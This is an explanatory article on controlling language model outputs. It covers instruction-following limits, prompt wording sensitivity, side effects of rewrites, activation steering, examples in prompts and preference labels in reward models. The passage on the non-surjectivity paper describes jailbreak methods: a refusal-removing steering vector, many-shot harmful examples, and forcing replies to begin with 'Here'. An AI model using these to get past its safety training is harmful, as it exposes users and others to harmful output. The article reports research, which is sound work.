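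How many rules a model can satisfy at once also depends on the kind of rule. A model satisfies a rule requiring a certain word once it writes that word, but every further sentence can break a rule about word count. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided given keywords 99.6% of the time but hit a target range on a readability formula only 60% of the time. At those rates, it would follow all of eight independent rules 97% of the time if each were as easy as avoiding keywords, but less than 2% of the time if each were as hard as the readability target.

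Even for one model and one kind of rule, the limit depends on how often the rule applies. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini lists of word replacements to carry out in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace.

The method of checking can also hide the decline. When Harada and colleagues tested lists of ten rules, 21% of answers followed every rule according to their checking programs, but 66% did according to GPT-4o, used as a judge. A company that uses a model to check its replies could therefore greatly overestimate how often they follow the rules.

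Arize's post says that frontier models became close to ten times better at following instructions in 12 months. The improvement on required words, which Arize itself calls a proxy, is large, but GPT-5.5's results on Vasileva's test show that it doesn't extend to every kind of rule. Some failures in Arize's test had nothing to do with memory. Claude Opus 4.7 refused lists of harmless words that together looked dangerous, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

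In a long list, it may matter where the important rules go. Kutomanov says that in IFScale, models broke late rules noticeably more often than early ones, especially when the list had 150 to 200 rules. Vasileva found almost no effect of position in lists of up to 12 rules, so the order probably matters little for a prompt as short as the shop's, at least if the rules don't conflict.

Business prompts can be long. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for AI agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of these instructions.

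GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the thresholds in these tests probably understate what the best models can now do. *LIFT* (2026) kept the number of rules for one section of a document fixed while adding rules for other sections. Each addition lowered performance on the original section by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano, but had almost no effect on the newer Kimi K3. This suggests the strongest models can keep rules for other sections from interfering with the one they are writing. They can still fail a long list, because the small chances of breaking each rule add up. *ComplexIF* (2026), published in November, spread rules over several turns of a conversation and still traced the difficulty to the number of rules rather than the length of the conversation.

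### How much the wording matters

The shop also has to choose how to phrase and lay out its rules. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's spacing, separators and capital letters could shift accuracy by up to 76 points on some models, as Eliav recounts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar findings, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. It also covers a study of 20 models in which rewording the prompts changed which models performed best.

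Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt when scored by a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. When the model wrote out its answer and a second model compared it with the correct one, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Lenient judging doesn't seem to explain the change, because human raters largely agreed with the second model. Sensitivity was also low on a mathematics test scored by a carefully written program that recognized equivalent answers.

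The correction is convincing for average accuracy, but individual answers varied more. In the sample that people rated, the prompt's wording changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of questions, and for 48% in an especially hard set. These changes can cancel out in the average. The study also covered only questions that have a correct answer. If the shop's mail software needs a particular layout, a correct reply in the wrong layout is a failure, and a strict scorer should mark it down.

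Measurements from 2026 still show sensitivity to changes in the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial frontier models were about as vulnerable to altered prompts as open ones, and that surface changes to the text did the most harm. Kutomanov describes a stricter test by Dong and colleagues, which credits a model only if it succeeds on every variant of a task, including paraphrases and versions with distracting additions. GPT-5 was the steadiest model and still lost 18.3% of its score. Some loss is inevitable under that standard because each variant is another chance to fail, as is each rule in a long list.

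Other results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to deal with first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices, although the paper warns that other rewordings might have an effect. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were usually more consistent across paraphrases, but gaps remained.

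*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 11 stylistic variants of each of 12,000 instructions and found that prompts with better average results were also more stable when their style changed. The gains from rephrasing can be modest, though. Wahle (2025) reports average improvements of about 6% on tasks such as summarization when a model reworded the instructions, in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*.

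The layout of a long list seems to matter less than its length. Eliav wrote the same rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and in Markdown, which marks headings and bullets with symbols. In every format, the models almost never followed all the rules in a list of 80. Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did 11 points worse with prose and 15 points worse with tables at 80 rules. Moving 160 rules from the system message to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. A layout that works for one model may therefore fail with its replacement.

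Wording appears to matter most where the standard is vague. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models reworded instructions for grading text and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models averaged only 0.40 across rewordings, compared with 0.89 when given the same instructions repeatedly and 0.80 for people given the reworded versions. Agreement was higher when the models judged whether evidence supported an answer (0.69) than when they rated the overall quality of open-ended replies (0.28).

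Most of those models were older. The team also tried GPT-5.1, but compared its grades with GPT-4o's, which doesn't measure how much rewording changes GPT-5.1's own grades. Combining grades from several wordings made the results more stable. The shop may need to combine grades this way for a rule like "be kind", which it can't check by counting words.

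## When a prompt changes more than it asks for

Suppose the shop finds its replies too curt and adds "be kinder" to the prompt. The replies become kinder but also three times as long. The extra length is a side effect, a change in the output that the user did not ask for. A test that only checks whether the model followed the instruction would miss it.

### Texts as points in a space

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects by scoring each text on four qualities of writing and treating the scores as coordinates in a space. The team chose reading difficulty, formality, length and lexical diversity, which is how varied the vocabulary is. A fixed formula calculates each score. For example, reading difficulty rises with longer sentences and longer words, while formality rises with the share of nouns and falls with the share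 of pronouns and verbs. The team rescaled each score so that the middle 95% of its sample texts covered the range from 0 to 1.

A user who wants a text rewritten is asking the model to move it from a source $z_0$ to a target $z^*$. The rewrite lands at some point $\hat{z}$. If $d = z^* - z_0$ is the change the user requested and $m = \hat{z} - z_0$ is the change the model made, then

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert = \lVert d - m \rVert$$

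$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lvert (d - m) \cdot d \rvert}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{1}{\lVert m \rVert} \left\lVert m - \frac{m \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d \right\rVert$$

Steering error is the straight-line distance between the rewrite and the target. Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot in the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality is how far the model moved the text at right angles to the requested direction, as a fraction of the total movement. Zero is the best score on all three.

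Suppose a text is scored only on reading difficulty and formality. It starts at (0.3, 0.5), and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.6, 0.5). The model's rewrite scores (0.5, 0.7), which is 0.1 too easy and 0.2 too formal. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.22. Difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested increase of 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality rose by 0.2, though the user wanted it unchanged. Dividing that by the total distance the text moved, 0.28, gives an orthogonality of 0.71.

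Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees. When a request names several qualities, a high score can mean that the model changed other qualities, that it changed the requested ones in the wrong proportions, or both. Suppose someone asks for a text to be much more formal (by 0.6) and longer (by 0.3), and the model raises both by 0.3. Orthogonality is then 0.32, even though nothing else has changed.

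### What happened with 2,048 goals

The main test used 64 source texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and TV recaps, with 32 targets for each text. Each target differed from its source in three of the four qualities, chosen at random. The prompt listed the changes, using "slightly" for small ones and "much" for large ones, and included an instruction to leave everything else alone.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Orthogonality barely improved with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median of any model, 0.718, which means the typical change it made was at an angle of about 46 degrees to the one requested.

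A prompt can have unrequested effects partly because some qualities of text usually go together. Text that is hard to read is often formal too. When a request mentioned only reading difficulty, Llama-3.3-70B tended to raise formality as well. Its median error was 0.404 when a request followed the usual pattern, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535 when it went against that pattern, such as harder but less formal. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models tested had the same difficulty. The shop's request for kindness and brevity may also go against a usual pattern, since apologies and explanations add length.

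The longer 2025 version of *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* includes an example in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked to make a casual Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The model turned "x" into "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The average word length rose from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which by itself raised the reading level by about seven school grades.

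These scores are only rough measures of what a reader would notice. When Llama-3.1-8B judged which of two versions was more formal or harder to read, its answers matched the formulas about 73% of the time, and for lexical diversity they matched 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from the judge's errors, because its answers matched a plain word count only 84% of the time. Still, a small shift in the mix of nouns and verbs may count as a side effect without bothering any reader.

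Chang and colleagues also tried better prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to plan its edits first, or suggested specific ones, such as using fewer contractions. Adding suggestions and dropping the instruction to change nothing else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, so the changes were closer to the requested size. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt. The instruction to change nothing else reduced side effects slightly, but it also seems to have limited the changes the user wanted.

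This search covered only a handful of templates and one small model. The instruction not to change "anything else" also didn't name the quality to protect. The shop could try a more specific prompt, such as "be kinder, but keep the reply under 40 words", which makes length another rule for the model to follow.

### Best-of-N as a test of what a model can write

If a model's rewrites keep missing the target, the model may be unable to write a good one, or it may just rarely do so. Best-of-N sampling can help show which is true. The researchers drew up to 128 rewrites from Llama-3.1-8B for each request and kept the one with the lowest steering error.

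With four draws, the median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one. The small model could evidently produce better rewrites than it usually did. After that, each doubling of $N$ lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so the five doublings from 4 draws to 128 can't have brought it below about 0.25.

If each draw has probability $p$ of producing a good answer, the probability of getting at least one in $N$ draws is $1 - (1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 1%, that is 4% with four draws and 72% with 128. Finding a good answer therefore shows that the model can write one with that prompt, but it may still be able to if none turns up. Here the formulas that defined the target were also used to choose the best answer, but the shop couldn't use a formula to choose the kindest one.

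### Training the model to hit the target

Training can make good rewrites common even if they were rare before. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for lower steering error. They simplified the task to two qualities, reading difficulty and formality. Each request asked for a change in only one, so any change in the other was a side effect. The table gives mean scores on 1,024 goals, built from 64 texts that the model had not seen in training.

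| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, and one answer from the trained model was closer to the target than the best of 128 from the original. Nearly all of the improvement came from making the requested change. Chang and colleagues write that mean orthogonality, their measure of side effects, fell from 0.147 to 0.121. But their table gives 0.121 for best-of-128 and 0.160 for the trained model, so side effects became slightly worse by this measure.

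That comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the original returned the source text unchanged in 135 of the 1,024 cases. An unchanged copy gets a perfect orthogonality score even though it fails the request completely. If all 135 copies scored zero, the average for the remaining answers was about 0.17, roughly the same as the trained model's 0.160. The original's mean miscalibration of 0.986 also suggests that it often did nothing, since a model that never changed anything would score exactly 1.

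After training, the copying disappeared. The model also learned some useful techniques. With the Reddit post, it still used longer words to sound formal, but it kept the text easy to read by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. But when asked to make another text informal, it added so many fillers such as "like" and "totally" that sentences grew from 23 words to 33 and the reading level went up.

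Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both qualities at once. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.114 higher for requests that went against the usual pattern than for those that followed it. After training, the gap was only 0.005, which they present as a sign that the model had learned to control the two qualities separately. But the gap closed mostly because scores got worse for requests that followed the pattern, from 0.216 to 0.322. Scores for requests that went against it improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. Copying may have made the earlier scores look better here too, so it's difficult to say how much the model gained.

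The last two rows of the table suggest why side effects are hard to train away. A model rewarded only for avoiding sideways movement almost eliminated it, but was worse than a copy at making the requested change. A reward based on the full steering error balances the two aims, but may not do so in the way a user wants.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

Best-of-N can find rare answers to one prompt, but it doesn't show whether a model can do things that no prompt would bring out. One way to look for such behavior is to edit the model's internal state directly. As a model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. To get a vector for kindness, the shop could average the activations for kind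 replies and subtract the average for curt ones.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost surely produces states that no prompt can produce. The intuition comes from counting. Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one state at a given layer and position, so the states that prompts can reach form a list of separate points in a continuous space. A random shift from one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction.

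Steering vectors aren't random, though. They come from the same model, so they might conceivably point from one prompt's state to another's. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues treat the gap between the two states as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r'(\theta) - \big(r(\theta) + v(\theta)\big) \rVert^2$$

Here $r'$ is the state that some other prompt produces, $r$ is the state before the edit and $v$ is the steering vector. For common model designs, $g$ is an analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The team constructed weights for which $g$ is not zero, which rules out the first case. Weights drawn at random before training therefore have zero probability of giving a match. For trained models, the argument relies on an earlier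 proof that training preserves a similar property, namely that different prompts lead to different states.

Someone could still deliberately choose a vector to make the edited state match another prompt's state at one token, but the paper proves that the two states would almost surely differ at the next token.

The team also searched for prompts that match steered activations in three models with about a billion weights or fewer. They steered with one vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an evil persona. A search algorithm recovered the original prompt every time from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. The closest match to the steered activations was usually the original prompt, which produced the model's normal behavior.

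The proof concerns exact matches between internal states, but users care about what the model writes, and many different states can lead to the same reply or almost the same probabilities. Similarly, there may be no prompt that makes the model write reply A exactly 90% of the time, but 90.001% would suit the shop just as well. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can get to a steered state. Their proof also assumes infinitely precise numbers, whereas computers round numbers. However, their searches also failed on a heavily rounded model.

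Their own experiments show that text can achieve much the same result as steering in a different way. When they put 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the model began to comply with harmful requests, even though its activations moved further away from the steered ones. Forcing replies to begin with the word "Here" raised Llama-3-8B's rate of compliance from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% that steering achieved. On a version of the model with special safety training, forcing the same first word never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Editing activations can evidently do things that a particular prompt can't, but the proof doesn't establish whether any prompt could have done them.

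Editing a model's activations to imitate a prompt is easier than writing a prompt to imitate such an edit. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, editing a single token's activations can have the same effect on an attention head (a part of the model that carries information between tokens) as adding a token to the prompt.

### Outputs that a model can produce but people can't reach

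For the shop, a more practical problem is that a suitable prompt may exist without anyone finding it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate this from the limits of the model. Let $r^*_X$ be the value to a user of the best output imaginable, $r^*_S$ the value of the best output the model can produce, and $r_h$ the value of what the user actually gets. Then

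$$r^*_X - r_h = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r_h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose a perfect reply is worth 10 points to the shop, the best reply the model can give is worth 9, and the manager's prompts get one worth 6. Then the model accounts for 1 point of the loss and the steering for 3.

To measure only the second gap, the researchers showed participants an output that a model had already generated and asked for a prompt that would make the same model reproduce it. This ensured that the model was able to produce the goal. In the main study, 277 people had five tries each at matching pictures from ten image models. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

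Even that improvement owed a lot to luck. The team had GPT-4o write variations on people's first prompts without seeing the goal or the resulting picture. The best of these variations gave 52% of the improvement people achieved with the same number of tries, and 87% when GPT-4o had 20 tries.

In a smaller study, which used text, 62 people tried to get one of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rewrite a news headline as a particular target version. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one result in five. The last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, so on average people made no progress.

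The text task was harder than most real ones because participants couldn't use words from the goal unless they were also in the original headline. One goal mentioned the TV series *The Sopranos*. A participant who apparently wanted to hint at the title asked the model to "highlight the high-pitched voice of the artist", and got a headline about "High Notes of Heredity". Someone in a real job could have typed the name. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But the picture task had no such word ban, and the shop's manager may similarly find a tone easy to recognize but hard to describe.

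Choosing between options seems to help with that. In another experiment, people wrote one prompt for a picture and then picked from variations the system suggested. With suggestions improved by reinforcement learning, the final picture was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who kept rewriting their prompts.

### Prompting compared with activation steering

Even so, prompting balanced control and quality better than editing activations did in several direct comparisons. The best known is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well different methods could make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. A judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of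 the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

Prompting averaged 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741, and the best activation steering method 0.543. Steering with the difference between two averages scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into meaningful features, scored 0.165, though Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this score understates what they can do. With better selection and labelling of features, the autoencoders scored close to one of the fine-tuning methods, which had scored well below prompting.

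Prompting's lead over steering grows as the request becomes more specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail, such as being enthusiastic, using celebratory emphasis and including the word "hooray". On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level. The strongest steering method fell from 2.94 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the most specific, and steering with the difference between averages fell from 2.76 to 0.07. Steering matched or beat prompting on some of the broad targets, so it might help the shop with a general tone, but it would be a poor way to enforce a particular phrase.

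Steering a model's style can also make its answers less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models to answer exam questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic. With prompting, the 8-billion-parameter model got 66% of the questions right and the 70-billion-parameter model 87%. With an automatic steering tool, accuracy fell to 46% and 73%. The tool produced more of the requested style than prompting, scoring 3.34 against 2.98 on the smaller model and 3.57 against 3.11 on the larger.

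However, prompting won partly because it hardly changed the answers. The larger model already scored 3.09 without any request for a style, so the prompt added only 0.02. An answer that hardly changes is unlikely to get worse, as with the copied texts in Chang and colleagues' experiment. It would be fairer to compare quality when the effects are equally strong.

Newer steering methods have narrowed or closed the gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations of some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods change every token equally. They trained a method to imitate the uneven pattern, using cases where prompting had worked. It scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model in AxBench, slightly ahead of 1.075 for prompting. The largest model they tested still followed more instructions about format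 and language when prompted (86%) than when steered (72%). *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reported that prompting remained the strongest method on AxBench, but that the new method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models.

Prompting and steering can also work together. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used both to control the topic, sentiment and reading level of summaries. Steering had more effect than prompting on small models and about the same effect on larger ones. Strong steering made the models repeat themselves and invent facts, and the best trade-off came from combining a prompt with moderate steering. Heyman and Vandeputte also added steering to the prompt, which raised the share of instructions their largest model followed from 86% to 93% with almost no loss of coherence.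 But combining the methods requires access to the model's activations, and companies that rent a commercial model usually control only the text.

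## Showing examples, and showing which answers were preferred

A preference that is hard to describe may be easier to show. A model can pick up several things from the shop's three old complaints and the replies its staff liked:

- the format, such as a letter followed by a reply with no heading or signature
- the range of outputs, here one or two sentences that open with an apology
- the topic, which is returning clothes to a shop
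- the task itself, meaning the rule that connects each letter to its reply, such as refusing refunds after 30 days

Shuffling the replies among the letters would leave the format, range and topic visible but lose the refund rule, which depends on which reply goes with which letter. Even correctly matched examples may leave the rule unclear. If all three refuse a refund, they fit "always refuse" as well as "refuse after 30 days", and a customer who writes on day 12 could get the wrong answer. The shop could prevent this by adding a letter from day 12 with a reply that grants the refund.

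### Early experiments on labels and order

In 2022, Min and colleagues found that models seemed to learn little from how inputs and outputs were paired in the examples. On classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, accuracy barely fell when they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. The examples still helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

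Models can still learn a rule from examples. A model that already knows what a positive review looks like only needs to learn which words to answer with, but no model could know the shop's refund rule in advance. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the shop's case. They replaced the category names for a set of customers' questions to a bank with meaningless ones such as "class_00". Llama 3.1 8B could learn what these names meant only from the examples in its prompt, yet with a suitable prompt layout it still sorted about 80% of the questions correctly.

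The same paper describes two other early findings. Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering the same examples could greatly change accuracy, and that the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in 2021 that small changes to a prompt, such as the choice of labels, could shift results by up to 30%, partly because models were biased towards certain labels regardless of the input.

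The 2021 paper proposed to correct this by calibration, which measures the lean and divides it out. Let $p(\ell \mid x)$ be the probability of label $\ell$ for input $x$, and $p(\ell \mid \varnothing)$ its probability when the input is something empty, such as "N/A". In its simplest form, the corrected probability is

$$q(\ell \mid x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x) \,/\, p(\ell \mid \varnothing)}{\sum_{\ell'} p(\ell' \mid x) \,/\, p(\ell' \mid \varnothing)}$$

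Suppose the shop has a model sort letters into "refund" and "no refund". For one letter, the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6, but it gives "refund" 0.7 even when the letter is just "N/A". Dividing each label's probability for the real letter by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, for "refund" and 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, for "no refund". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "refund" has a probability of 0.39, so the decision changes to "no refund". This correction works for a short list of labels but is harder to apply to whole replies like A, because there are too many possible replies to rebalance.

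### Many examples, and models that reason

Models can now read much longer prompts, so a prompt can include dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, which is called many-shot prompting. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, confirmed earlier findings that as more examples are added, classification improves steadily and the order of the examples matters less. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve examples left the average result of small models unchanged, even though the models' attention favoured later examples. But an average can hide large changes for individual prompts, which matters to the shop because it will use only one.

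More examples don't always help. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) asked five small models whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples worked as well as, or better than, a larger number. With only one example in the prompt, its label made a significant difference for most of the models.

Examples can even do harm when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave such models problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, together with worked solutions to similar problems. One solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied steps that didn't apply.

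Chung and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, got 66.2% of geometry problems right with 16 worked examples and 73.1% with 128. But this compares many examples with few, so it doesn't show that 128 are better than none. The two groups also chose examples differently. Wang, Liang and colleagues picked the most similar problems, but Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks the most similar examples did worse than an unselected set. Chung and colleagues also found that order mattered more as they added worked examples, whereas in classification it mattered less.

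*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concluded that worked examples mainly help strong models format their answers, and that prompts without examples usually did best. But the shop's task depends more on taste than on mathematics, and examples still seem useful for that kind of task. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples improved text classification in most settings, with larger gains on subjective tasks. They raised Qwen3-8B's score on a sarcasm test by 10 points when it answered directly, but slightly lowered its score on a test of sorting questions by type.

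DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, also did better with examples when sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. A likely reason is that the model can't work out by reasoning alone where the line between four and five stars falls in a particular set of reviews. The shop's idea of a kind reply is a similar convention.

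### The character between the examples

Su and colleagues also tested 30 characters as separators between demonstrations, including commas, hash signs and line breaks, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points for three small open models and 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B. By changing the separator, they could put any of the three small models in first place.

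GPT-4o had the widest gap, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average over all 30 was 69.3%, so the question mark was unusually bad. The testing set-up was simple and wasn't designed to get the best score from any model. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect answers in an unexpected format, as Hua and colleagues found for changes in wording. The models also all date from 2024.

A simple remedy is to add a line to the prompt that names the separator. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on a test of common sense from 52.2% to 77.8%, though the gains were much smaller in some other cases. Line breaks also worked well as separators across models. Fine-tuning one small model on text with varied separators did not help, possibly because the training data contained no prompts with examples in them. It makes sense for the shop to put each example on a new line and state in the prompt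 how the examples are separated.

### What examples of good replies leave open

Good formatting can't supply information that the examples lack. A second shop might have the same refund rule and favourite reply, A, but because its customers hate long emails, it ranks the replies A, C, B, D instead of the first shop's A, B, C, D. If both shops show the model only replies like A, their prompts may be identical. The model will then answer both in the same way, so its answers can't fit both rankings.

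This makes no difference as long as the model can write something like A. But suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 45, wants to know about repairs, and complains about the delivery. A kind reply to all three points may take 150 words, while a short one may sound curt. The first shop would want the long reply and the second the short one. Three more demonstrations of A, all answering simple letters, wouldn't help the model choose.

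The shop could instead show the model which reply it prefers in each of several pairs:

> Our staff compared these pairs of replies to a customer who asked for a refund on day 45.
>
> 1. Preferred: "I'm sorry the jacket didn't work out. Refunds end after 30 days, so I can't return your money." Rejected: the same two sentences, followed by four paragraphs about the policy.
> 2. Preferred: the long reply from pair 1. Rejected: "No. Refunds end after 30 days."
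> 3. Preferred: "No. Refunds end after 30 days." Rejected: "I'm sorry the jacket didn't work out. I've returned your money today."
>
> Answer the next letter with the kind of reply our staff would prefer.

(A real prompt would include the long reply in full.) These three pairs determine the whole order, provided the shop's preferences contain no cycle. The second shop would write different pairs, so the two prompts would no longer be the same.

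The new prompt also adds a risk. It includes a reply that grants the refund, and only the word "rejected" marks that reply as a mistake. A model influenced by the content of the replies but only weakly by their labels would treat granting the refund as one of several acceptable ways to answer a complaint.

### Swapping the labels

In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether reward models use such labels. Each model received four of a user's past comparisons, each with one answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and had to predict which of two new answers the same user would prefer. The team then swapped the labels in some or all of the past comparisons without changing the answers.

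Because the users were simulated, the team could check what each swap implied. In one dataset, for example, some users always prefer the more helpful answer and the rest always prefer the more honest one. The team kept a swap only if every kind of user who fitted the swapped labels would prefer the other new answer, so a model that used the labels perfectly would have changed its prediction every time.

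After the swap, the labels described a user with the opposite taste, but the models changed on average only 14.05% of the predictions they had previously got right.

To check whether the models used the past comparisons at all, the team measured accuracy on the training data with and without them. On the dataset with two kinds of user, including the comparisons raised accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1% for a Qwen model and from 49.6% to 99.8% for a Llama model. The models were clearly using something in the examples, but the swaps suggest that it mostly wasn't the labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues infer that the models used the content of the examples but largely missed which answers the user preferred. They suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

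However, those accuracy figures overstate the models' ability. On new prompts from the same dataset, the Qwen model got only 53.3% right and the Llama model 51.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The earlier figures may be higher because of memorization, since a model could use the four past comparisons to recognize a case from its training and recall the answer without learning anything about the user's taste. If the models never learned to infer taste from comparisons, that would help explain why reversing the comparisons had little effect.

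The team also explicitly instructed the Qwen model to pay attention to the labels. On the dataset with two kinds of user, the share of predictions that changed rose from 6.8% to 9.0%. On a similar dataset with four kinds, the share fell from 20.8% to 8.2%, and accuracy also fell.

These were reward models with about half a billion and one billion weights, which the team had trained to output a score. A chat assistant is usually far larger, has learned to follow instructions, and writes text, so the 14.05% doesn't tell the shop how often an assistant would overlook its labels. But the shop can run the same test on its own prompt by swapping "preferred" and "rejected" and comparing the replies. If nothing changes, the labels probably aren't having much effect. (An assistant might also resist the swapped labels because its training favours polite and accurate replies.)

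### Building the direction into the model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues got better results by using each past comparison to make a small, temporary change to the reward model's weights. For a weight matrix $W$, the change is

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\, (k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers inside the model, $v$ is a direction linked to higher scores, and $\eta$ is the step size. Swapping the labels swaps $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$, which reverses the change.

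Suppose the model initially favours the first of two new answers by 0.2 points, and the past comparisons add 0.5, for a lead of 0.7. If all the labels on those comparisons are swapped, they subtract 0.5 instead, and the first answer ends up 0.3 points behind. If the comparisons had added only 0.1, the swap would have reduced the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, and the prediction would have stayed the same. In the experiments, 77.81% of correct predictions changed after a swap.

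The formula guarantees some response to the labels, so that figure is partly a result of the design. Accuracy on new prompts is better evidence that the method works. The table gives the results for the Qwen model. The third dataset, PersonalLLM, simulates users by combining the scores of ten other reward models in different proportions.

| Use of past comparisons | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | PersonalLLM |
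|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Placed in the context | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Used to change the weights | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The benefit is large on the first dataset and smaller on the others. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so the shop couldn't use it with a commercial model it can only prompt.

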